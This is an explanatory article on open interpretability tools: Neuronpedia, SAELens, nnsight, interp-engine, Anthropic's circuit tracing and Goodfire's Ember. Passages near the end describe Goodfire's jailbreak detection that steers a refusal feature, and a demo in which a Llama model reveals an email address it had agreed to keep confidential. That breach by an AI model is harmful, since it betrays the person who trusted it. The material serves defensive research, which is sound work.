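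The dictionary's makers first upload the weights to Hugging Face, then add an entry to a registry inside SAELens, Decode Research's library for training and loading dictionaries. The entry lists the base model, the location of the files, the L0 and the intended address of the Neuronpedia pages. If the files aren't in SAELens's own format, the entry also names a function that converts them.

Next, a program called SAEDashboard runs text through the model and the dictionary and records where each feature is active. For feature 82,294, the text was 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. Decode Research estimates that this step takes 30 minutes to a few hours.

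The sample is less than a thousandth of the text Google used to train each Gemma Scope dictionary. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 73% chance of never firing in the sample. A feature whose page has no examples therefore isn't necessarily dead, and anyone looking for a rare behaviour should also test the dictionary on text where that behaviour occurs.

SAEDashboard also works out which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. It multiplies the feature's direction $d$, its column in $W_{dec}$, by the model's output matrix $W_U$, which turns the final activation into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary:

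$$\ell = W_U\,d$$

The page shows the tokens with the highest and lowest entries in $\ell$. They are only a rough guide, because the calculation skips whatever the later layers do with the feature. They can also seem to contradict the feature's label, because the label describes the text on which the feature is active, not the tokens it promotes. For example, Neuronpedia labels one Gemma Scope 2 feature "documentation links and related topics", yet "documentation" is among the tokens it suppresses most, and "Introduction" and "Installation" are among those it promotes. After the word "documentation", the model may well predict a chapter heading.

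GPT-4o-mini wrote the label for feature 82,294 using a method from OpenAI that gives a language model tokens and the feature's activation on each. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a language model also scores some labels out of 100, and users can vote on labels or add their own. Decode Research uses Delphi, a library from EleutherAI, to generate and score labels.

EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Neuronpedia has over 64 million Gemma Scope 2 features, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). At the same cost per feature, labelling them all would cost about $55,000 with Llama, $360,000 with Claude or $8.5 million using the earlier methods.

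To publish the results, the contributor converts them to Neuronpedia's format and emails the team, which uploads them to public storage. Each feature then has an address made up of a model, a source and an index. The source for feature 82,294 is "17-llamascope-res-131k", which stands for layer 17, Llama Scope, residual stream and 131,000 features.

Visitors can search for features in two ways. The first compares the meaning of a query with that of the labels, so a search for "cat" also finds features labeled "feline" and "tabby". The second runs the visitor's text through the model and ranks the features by how strongly they respond. The second method takes more computing power, but it can find a feature whose label is wrong or missing.

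To steer a model on Neuronpedia, a visitor picks a feature, sets its strength and compares the model's answers with and without the change. Fixing the random seed makes the comparison fairer, because some of the difference could otherwise be due to chance. Users can also supply their own vectors, which lets them steer with directions that didn't come from a dictionary.

Neuronpedia's API provides everything on a feature's page as structured data, and its Python package fetches that data by model, source and index. Researchers can also download a whole dictionary's labels and examples in bulk.

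### From a game to a database

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) recounts that the project soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote explanations of what neurons responded to, and language models scored them. The game collected over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

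Lin came to think that the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, on the advice of the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom, he closed the game and began hosting dictionaries for other researchers. An API followed in March 2024.

In March 2025 Lin released the code under the MIT licence, after the team had put most new functions on hold for two months to clean it up. He released the site's public data at the same time, more than 4 terabytes covering 11 models, with over 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. An average of about 50 activations per feature is enough to show what a feature responds to, but researchers who need its activation on every token of a text still have to run the model.

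Neuronpedia now lists 40 models and over 5 terabytes of data. It advertises a search over 50 million features, which is probably an old figure, since Gemma Scope 2 alone has more. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

The collection includes dictionaries from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Goodfire, and from individual researchers such as Andy Arditi, who contributed dictionaries for gpt-oss, which the large suites don't cover. The site now also offers tools other than dictionaries. It draws attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, an open library from researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme, and several of its most prominent tools now use other methods from Anthropic.

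### Libraries for reading and changing activations

Most programming work with dictionaries needs one library for the dictionary and another for the model. SAELens handles the dictionary, and TransformerLens and nnsight are the usual choices for the model. In the example in Decode Research's *SAELens*, the user names a release and one entry in it, and the library fetches a 16,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12. The user then needs the model library to get activations from layer 12 of the matching model.

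The two libraries started from opposite designs, but both let a researcher pause a model partway through its computation, copy or replace its activations, and then resume. The places where this is possible are called hook points.

TransformerLens, which dates from 2022, originally contained a rewritten version of every model it supported. The rewritten models all had the same structure and the same names for their parts, so an experiment written for GPT-2 could run on Llama with few changes. But somebody had to rewrite each new architecture by hand, which TransformerLens's maintainers call the biggest pain point of the first two major versions. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds that the rewritten models can give slightly different numbers from the originals.

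nnsight instead works directly on the models in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running them. It gets the original numbers, and researchers can use a new model as soon as Transformers supports it. But the names of the parts vary. The layers of GPT-2 are under "transformer.h" and those of Llama under "model.layers", so code written for one fails on the other.

Changes to Transformers can also break nnsight code without anyone noticing. In version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a list-like container. Dumas writes that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the first item from the tuple used to get the activations for every prompt in a batch. After the change, the same code could get only the first prompt's activations without raising an error.

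Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer on top of nnsight, to deal with both problems. It uses the same names for the parts of more than 50 model variants and tests each model as it loads. The tests include checks that activations have the expected shape and that changing them affects the output. Dumas says the tests caught the version 4.54 problem on the first day, but warns that they could miss subtler bugs.

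The two designs have since moved closer together. TransformerLens 3.0 wraps models from the Transformers library instead of requiring a rewritten copy of each. By default, activations match those of the original model, and a compatibility layer keeps older experiments running. TransformerLens now supports over 9,000 models in more than 50 architecture families, by its maintainers' count.

These libraries don't help researchers whose computers are too small to run the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the project behind nnsight, runs large open models on its own servers for outside researchers. They write experiments in nnsight and send them to NDIF, where the model is already in memory and several people's experiments can share one copy. In a comparison by NDIF, setup time on a university-style computing cluster grew almost in proportion to model size because each job had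 to load the weights first, a step that experiments on NDIF skipped.

NDIF gives researchers much more freedom than a typical hosted API because they can write their own operations on the activations instead of choosing from a fixed set. They still depend on NDIF to keep the model they need online. If it doesn't, they can run the same nnsight code on other hardware, provided they can find enough of it.

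### interp-engine

A website that runs models for many visitors at once needs speed, which research libraries have tended to neglect. In January 2026 Neuronpedia was using nnsight for several models, including Llama 3.3 70B. By the end of August it had its own software, interp-engine, which Decode Research released as open source.

interp-engine is built on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models quickly. Part of vLLM's speed comes from processing tokens from many requests together. This makes steering harder to implement, because if one of ten users in a batch wants to turn up a feature, the software must change that user's activations and leave the other nine alone. *vLLM-Lens*, a post about a similar tool that its developers released through a UK government repository, describes one solution. The tool keeps track of where each request's tokens begin and end in the batch,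 and applies the change only to that stretch.

Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, says that interp-engine has 34 standard hook points with the same names across models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Ordinary vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of the Transformers library on large models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a demonstration on that model, interp-engine was about 7 times faster and produced the same output. The two figures probably differ because throughput measures work across many simultaneous requests, while the demonstration appears to time a single answer.

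Both figures come from interp-engine's own developers, but tests of vLLM-Lens suggest that gains of this size are realistic. Its developers recorded activations from one layer of OPT-30B, an older Meta model, while it generated 1,000 answers. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was also 10.6 times faster than the version of nnsight that uses vLLM, though the developers expected a forthcoming nnsight release to close that gap on a single processor. They also acknowledge tuning their tool on the cluster they used for the test.

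Decode Research checked interp-engine's output on more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability software, and found errors in some of the other programs. It published the scripts, so outsiders can repeat the checks. Lin says the extra speed allows higher usage limits, longer texts and larger models for Neuronpedia's visitors.

### What a private copy can replace

Researchers who relied on Goodfire's Ember could not run it themselves, but any group can run the whole Neuronpedia site on its own machines, with public data or with dictionaries it doesn't want to share. A group can also keep the website and connect it to a different program for running models. *Decode*, the fundraising page of Neuronpedia's operator, Decode Research, describes both the code and the data as MIT-licensed. If Decode Research shut down or began to charge, others could host a copy of the site,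 and the 5 terabytes of data would fit on one large hard drive.

Restoring the live tools would be harder. A new installation starts with an empty database and no model running. Importing the data for one dictionary can take up to an hour, and an interrupted import doesn't resume. Users have to check for themselves whether a download is complete. The local setup supports only one model server at a time. Searching the labels requires an OpenAI account, because OpenAI's service turns each query into numbers for comparison. Without an account, the search returns nothing.

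A private copy of Neuronpedia protects its records better than its services, because labels and example passages need only storage, while steering Llama 3.3 70B needs a data-centre processor.

### Where the shared tools are fragile

Much of this software depends on very few people. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Lin as the site's primary contributor and offers no warranty that anything on it works. When he released the code, Lin wrote that his team's shortage of engineering time was delaying collaborations with researchers. He hoped outsiders would add the technical parts, but expected his team to keep doing most of the work in the near term. TransformerLens has been in a similar position. A request on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, sought $10,000 for the maintainer building what became version 3.0.

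Running models is the hardest part of Neuronpedia's service to extend to every model on the site, because each one needs a separate server process that occupies memory even when nobody is using it. Visitors can still view the stored pages for a model without a server process, but they can't steer it or test its features on new text. Faster software lets each processor serve more people, but a rarely used model still takes up memory while it is loaded.

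Even the stored pages can take a while to complete. Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. In late January, Chanin and colleagues reported that pages and labels for some of its models were still unfinished and that they expected to complete them by mid-February. In April, the page for the "documentation links" feature still had no example passages. The page lists the feature as active on 0.006% of tokens, which would be about 190 tokens in a sample of the usual size, so examples probably existed but weren't on the site.

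Lin called poor documentation the biggest risk of the 2025 release because others might not be able to use the code. A year later, the README on Ecosyste.ms still marked the instructions for adding a new dictionary as under construction, although outside contributors need them most. Some documentation was also out of date. In March 2026, Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* still offered bulk downloads for only some dictionaries and invited readers to request the rest by email, although Lin had made all the public data available a year earlier.

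## Methods developed on closed models and released for open ones

Several of the newest tools on Neuronpedia come from Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models but doesn't let anyone download them. The best known is circuit tracing, a method for finding out which features led a model to a particular output. In March 2025 Anthropic published the method together with findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time. It didn't release Haiku's weights or dictionaries, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku. Two months later it released circuit-tracer, which lets outsiders apply the method to open models.

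### Building an attribution graph

Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph for one prompt and the model's next token. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a graph might show a path from Dallas to Austin through features for Texas, a direct path from Dallas to Austin, or both.

The builder first replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features there are

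$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\,x^\ell)$$

and the predicted MLP output is

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Anthropic also trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. When this transcoder replaced its MLPs, the research model chose the same next token as before on half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

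Single-layer transcoders make graphs harder to read because they repeat a concept at each layer that carries it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter graph can hide real steps. In this example, it left out Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other.

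A replacement that agrees with the model half the time can't reliably explain a particular output. Researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoders missed on the prompt being studied, $\epsilon = y - \hat{y}$, at every layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The result, which Anthropic calls the local replacement model, reproduces the original activations and output exactly. Because the error terms make up any difference, this would happen even with poor transcoders, so the match doesn't show that the transcoders found the right mechanism. Each error term becomes a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace a path back beyond it.

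The next step is to calculate how much each node directly affects each later one. With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\,e_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and $J$ describes how the fixed parts of the network carry a change from one to the other. This is the formula for single-layer transcoders. Cross-layer ones need a sum over the layers to which the source writes. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its value before the threshold. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, points out that this value is also informative for features that stayed inactive.

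Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the builder then prunes the graph. The software takes the absolute value of every edge and scales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

If a Texas feature supplies 40% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, and that feature supplies 50% of the input to the output "Austin", the path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the Texas feature's influence. The software keeps nodes in order of influence, starting with the highest, until they account for a chosen share of the total. On one acronym prompt, Anthropic's default threshold of 80% left 55 nodes, and a threshold of 95% left 236.

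Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. Automatic labelling has particular trouble with features that predict the next token. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled "citation numbers". The number 8 always followed its strongest activations, and a method that also uses the following token labelled it "say 8".

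The finished graph is a hypothesis about the model. To test it, researchers change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. The graph for Haiku adding 36 and 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. That answer is still about the right size, but it ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiments support the division into separate paths but leave some details unexplained.

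In a broader test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions for the layer right after a change were reasonably accurate, but errors grew considerably over later layers.

Circuit tracing also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". In another case, Haiku refused an obfuscated request to write malware, but nearly all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

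### What circuit-tracer lets outsiders do

Besides the methods paper, Anthropic released a companion paper with ten investigations of Haiku's behaviour, interactive graphs, and example passages for thousands of features. Readers who think Anthropic mislabelled a feature in a graph can check the feature's example passages, but they have to use an open model to try another prompt or change a feature.

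| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open models with circuit-tracer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and transcoder weights | Anthropic keeps them | Anyone can download them |
| Existing graphs | Anyone can view those Anthropic published | Anyone can view and share them |
| Graphs for new prompts | Only Anthropic can make them | Anyone can make them |
| Changing features | Only Anthropic can do it | Anyone can do it |

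Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library, with two of the method's developers as mentors, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The first version came with transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma transcoders came from Google's first Gemma Scope, so Anthropic's release depended partly on a competitor's earlier one.

Neuronpedia initially offered graphs on demand only for Gemma 2 2B. Its users had generated almost 5,000 by mid-June, two weeks after launch. Researchers with other models or software could upload their own graphs in a file format based on Anthropic's, and people at Goodfire and EleutherAI did. Lin also put Anthropic's Haiku graphs on the site, where visitors can view them next to the Gemma ones.

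Version 0.2.0 of the library later added support for cross-layer transcoders, and Neuronpedia announced open ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma at the same time. Chanin and colleagues explain that version 0.3.1, from January 2026, can run any model in the Transformers library once a user has written a short mapping of its parts. This feature uses nnsight and is still experimental. It is slower than the original way of running models and needs more memory.

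A model also needs transcoders before anyone can trace it. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the library's page on Python's public software index, lists sets for five families:

- Gemma 2 2B
- Llama 3.2 1B
- Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters
- gpt-oss 20B
- Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters

The larger Gemma 2 cross-layer transcoder has 2.5 million features, a twelfth as many as Haiku's largest. The Gemma 3 and Qwen3 transcoders are single-layer. A graph made with these open transcoders may therefore be less complete than one of Anthropic's, even when the software is identical.

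Other groups have reimplemented or extended the method. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, Attribute, and Goodfire built its own version for internal use. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes new transcoders trained for Gemma 3 4B to trace how it handles images and text together. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team addressed the attention problem with a tool on Neuronpedia that traces Qwen3 1.7B using features for attention as well as MLPs. The tool also shows which pairs of features made one token attend to another. The team could add this because it had the model's weights.

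### What happened when others tried it

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared their results in a joint write-up. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings, though small models often behaved in less interesting ways than Haiku. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B first activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features. The graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to combine reasoning with a memorised association.

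The group also compared cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic prefers, with single-layer ones. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the cross-layer transcoders captured more of the computation at similar levels of sparsity. On GPT-2, they kept this advantage when both types had the same number of parameters, though single-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

The most detailed follow-up concerns planning. In the companion paper, Anthropic reported that Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activated a feature for "rabbit" and then wrote a line about hunger that could end in that word. Changing that feature changed both the final word and the words before it.

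In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for similar behaviour in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted the behaviour as planning only if a feature caused the model both to produce a particular word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

The first test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can say "accountant". The 14B model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Graphs for the 14B model contained "accountant" features that were active before the article. Turning these features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the errors, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect where the right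 answer was "a", which is the more common article.

Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether "accountant" features favour "an" directly, which would require no planning. When they repeated the experiment with all other features held fixed, the effect became much weaker, so the "accountant" features apparently work partly through other features that choose the article. They conclude that Qwen3 does plan in this simple case.

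Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The researchers had the models complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the new second line and from the original one, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the new line to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the new line. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both lines. They found hints of planning over short phrases in the 8B and 14B models, such as a "say night" feature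 before "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

A university group could run this kind of study. The experiments need a GPU with at least 40 GB of memory and take about a day on an H200. Hanna and Ameisen say the main obstacle is the lack of open transcoders for large models.

### Testing the method and testing the finding

The couplet result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku. Haiku may plan in a way that Qwen3 14B doesn't, which is consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning improves with size. Hanna and Ameisen also used single-layer transcoders, and their rules for finding rhyme features missed some. But Anthropic's couplets may have been unusually favourable examples. Finding out would require running the 985-line test on Haiku. Only Anthropic can do that, because API customers can check whether a Claude model rhymes but can't remove its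 "rabbit" feature.

The same limit applies to successful replications. The Gemma graph makes it more believable that circuit tracing finds real intermediate steps, and that models in general reach Austin through Texas. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the two models' graphs for this kind of reasoning look alike, even though Claude is much larger. This is reasonable indirect support for the Haiku finding but not a test of it, because Gemma could work this way whether or not Haiku does. The Gemma result also doesn't show whether Anthropic's transcoders and labels were accurate on the prompts used for Haiku.

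Evidence of a flaw in the method transfers more easily. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that transcoders can break up geometric structure in a model's activations. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Anthropic reported such features in Haiku, and the suppression experiments showed that they affect its answers. But the table may partly reflect how transcoders divide up the computation, and this doubt extends to Haiku because its transcoders are also trained to produce sparse features.

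Open models are therefore better for finding faults in circuit tracing than for confirming its results on Claude. An outside group could check the Haiku findings directly only if Anthropic let it run experiments on the model. Anthropic could host those experiments on its own servers without sharing the weights.

The replications so far are also not fully independent of Anthropic. Ameisen, a lead developer of the method, works there, Hanna did the planning study on Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic staff co-wrote the joint report. Both groups still published results that complicate the original account. EleutherAI's separate library is a useful check because a bug in circuit-tracer would be unlikely to appear in both.

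### Further releases in 2026

Anthropic has continued to release methods through Neuronpedia. The Assistant Axis, from January 2026, is a direction in activation space associated with a chat model's default assistant character. Researchers can use it to monitor whether a conversation is pulling the model away from that character, and to cap the activations so that the model drifts less. The release includes code, the direction and a demonstration on Llama 70B, where visitors can compare the capped and normal models on their own conversations. Chanin and colleagues say the capped model gives fewer harmful and sycophantic answers but is "not unbreakable". Outsiders can test this claim because the model is open.

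Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), introduced in May, turn activations into ordinary text. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the activation from the description. Most of the training needs no human-written descriptions, because each description is scored by how closely the recovered activation matches the original. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), Anthropic released a library for training and loading NLAs and trained a verbaliser and reconstructor for each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia runs both pairs. By default, users can get explanations for up to 1,920 tokens an hour through its API, and those who need more can request a higher limit or train an NLA with the library.

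Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs confabulate, and they ask for benchmarks to measure how reliable the descriptions are. With both models open, researchers can compare a description with the results of other methods, such as a dictionary for the same model. Lin and Chanin also gave SAE feature directions to the verbaliser and sometimes got sensible labels. They don't know why this works and stress that they didn't test it systematically.

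The Jacobian lens followed in July. Neuronpedia credits it to Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic and says it reveals a "global workspace" in language models. That term comes from cognitive science, where it means a store of information that many separate processes can use at once. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which describe how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. Interpretability researchers usually call a tool a "lens" if it translates a model's intermediate activations into something readable.

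OpenAI has studied weight-sparse transformers, models in which most connections are zero so that their circuits are easier to follow. It trained a small one on Python code and worked with Neuronpedia on a public viewer for that same model. The viewer covers only the MLPs, and Neuronpedia warns that the work isn't fully validated. Still, visitors can compare OpenAI's account with the model it describes, which they can't do for Haiku. Studying a small model built to be easy to interpret, however, may reveal little about how OpenAI's commercial models work.

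## Proprietary platforms and the case of Goodfire

The public dictionaries were all made for models that anyone can download. A company that has trained its own model for chat, genomics or robotics can't use these dictionaries on it, and probably can't make new ones unless it employs interpretability researchers. Goodfire, founded in 2024, sells interpretability help to such companies. It has also published some of its dictionaries, and for about 14 months it offered Ember, a hosted service for two Llama models.

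### What a customer buys

Hosted access saves a customer from having to run the model. With Ember, Goodfire supplied the dictionary, the labels and the processors. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of APIs, describes Ember as offering text generation in the same format as OpenAI's API, plus functions for finding, inspecting and steering features. A developer with a chatbot built on OpenAI's API could therefore have switched to Ember without rewriting much code.

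None of this helps a customer with a different model, so Goodfire also sends research engineers to work with the customer's team. These engagements can easily cost seven figures, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer.

Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, gives the company's own account of two successes in this kind of work. Goodfire says it traced unstable behaviour in a robotics team's model to brittle features inside the model. It also says it cut a language model's hallucinations by 58% by using interpretability to guide training, and that each intervention cost about a ninetieth as much as having another language model judge the answers.

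### The research preview of 2024

Goodfire's first public product, in September 2024, was a free chat website running Llama 3 8B with a dictionary attached. Visitors could see which features had influenced an answer, change them and compare the results.

A dictionary has far too many features for a visitor to try one by one, so Goodfire needed a way to suggest good candidates. For a chosen token in the answer, its software calculated how sensitive the token's score was to each feature at each position in the text, then added up the positions:

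$$s_j = \sum_i \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{ij}}\,(\pi - \bar{\pi})$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $i$, $\pi$ is the logit of the chosen token, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average excludes features that raise the logits of nearly all tokens. The website showed the features with the highest totals. A derivative predicts only the effect of a small change, so visitors still had to steer the feature to see what it did.

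Visitors could set a feature anywhere from $-h_{max}$ to $h_{max}$, where $h_{max}$ was the highest value Goodfire had seen for it. The encoder never produces negative values, but negative settings were useful for blocking behaviours. Blocking a behaviour was harder than encouraging it because the dictionary often had several "echo" features that responded to similar text. Turning up one of them was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing it frequently meant turning down more than one. Some features had little or no effect even though they looked very similar to ones that worked. Goodfire guessed that the model spreads these concepts over several layers.

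The product also influenced how Goodfire trained its dictionaries. Goodfire tried mixing web text and other sources into the training data. This produced a wider range of features, many of them interpretable, but more features were dead or very rare, and the rest seemed less suitable for steering. Since the product was a chat interface, Goodfire used only chatbot conversations. It did the same for the dictionaries it later published, so researchers who download them get tools designed for steering a chatbot, even if they want to study something else.

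In Goodfire's experience, steering works best with narrower, sparser dictionaries trained on the model's middle layers. Classifying text is likely to benefit from wider dictionaries, trained on early or late layers depending on the task.

### Ember

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 and called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Ember served Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire said its early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and two AI safety and testing firms, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

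The most distinctive function of Goodfire's software was Auto Steer. A user described the behaviour they wanted in a short prompt, and Auto Steer chose the features and how far to turn them up or down. Users could also set a single feature by hand.

Ember could also use features to classify text. In one example, Goodfire built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to judge the sentiment of financial text. The tree used three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was right 75% of the time. Anyone can follow how such a classifier reaches its answer, which is an advantage over asking a language model. The accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess would have been right.

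A third use combined detection and steering. When the software detected the pattern of a jailbreak, an attempt to get the model to ignore its safety training, it turned up a refusal feature. Goodfire tested this on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset, and said it made the model much more resistant without affecting performance, speed or cost. Steering only when needed is sensible because a refusal feature that is always turned up can make a model refuse many harmless requests, as it did in the Qwen3 experiment by He and colleagues. The benefit depends on how rarely the detector mistakes an ordinary prompt for a jailbreak.

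*Why you should care about AI interpretability* (AI Engineer, 2025) recounts a live demonstration by Mark Bissell of Goodfire. He gave a Llama model his email address and told it to keep the address confidential. The model agreed, then revealed the address as soon as he asked. Bissell clicked on the word "confidential" in its earlier reply, found a feature for sensitive information and raised it by about 60%. The model then refused to give the address. AI Engineer rightly adds that one refusal is far from a guarantee. The demonstration also didn't test whether Bissell could have got the same result by chance or with a better prompt.

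In a second demonstration, the software monitored a feature for drinks and consumer brands while the model answered a question about what to drink with pizza. When the feature became active, the software inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola, and the model did so in the same answer. An ordinary API doesn't allow this because it doesn't expose the activations, so a developer has to write all the instructions in advance or wait for the text to appear.

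### Why steering had a sweet spot

In another test, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, the answer had a few touches of pirate speech, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model had begun giving measurements in knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but Claude, which scored the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave that answer a high mark.

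Any service that uses a language model as judge to tune steering automatically could run into this problem. A customer would see a good score and a convincing imitation of a pirate, and might not check whether the statements about astronomy were correct. Goodfire suggested having the judge check factual accuracy as well, but warned that there could be other problems it hadn't found.

Goodfire did not know in 2024 why steering damaged the model's knowledge. Balsam now has an explanation for the narrow range in which Ember worked well, which he gave in the podcast. Models often arrange related concepts along a curve, and ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line that leaves the curve. His example is the days of the week, which form a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Friday are about 154 degrees apart, and the point halfway along the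 straight line between them is at a distance of

$$\cos(77.1^\circ) \approx 0.22$$

from the centre. No day is anywhere near that point, and the later layers have seldom had to deal with such an activation. Balsam says Goodfire gets much better control by following the curve. This fits the pirate test in a general way, though the test didn't measure whether the activations had left a curve.

### The published dictionaries

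When Goodfire launched Ember, it promised to publish the dictionaries behind it. Less than three weeks later, on 10 January 2025, it released two on Hugging Face, the layer-50 dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and a layer-19 dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B with an average of 91 active features. The release did not include the dictionary for Llama 3 8B from the research preview.

The free files also brought people to Ember, Goodfire's hosted service. The company's instructions and example notebooks used Ember, which was also the only source of Goodfire's feature labels. This is an ordinary commercial arrangement, and researchers benefited because they could use the files without the service.

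Goodfire did something similar with images in 2025 through Paint With Ember, a web app where visitors chose a concept, such as a pyramid or a lion's face, and painted it onto a canvas. The app then raised the matching features in that part of the picture. Bissell painted an "opening mouth" feature onto a lion and made it roar by turning up the feature's strength. Goodfire published the dictionary behind the app, along with its findings, in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*. The app has since closed, but the dictionary was a separate release.

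### The notice of February 2026

In April 2025, Goodfire described Ember as its flagship platform in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Ten months later, it added the deprecation notice to its posts on the research preview and on Llama 3.3 70B. A deprecated service may stay online for a while, but its owner advises against using it and no longer promises to maintain it. AI Engineer treats both the interface and the API as historical.

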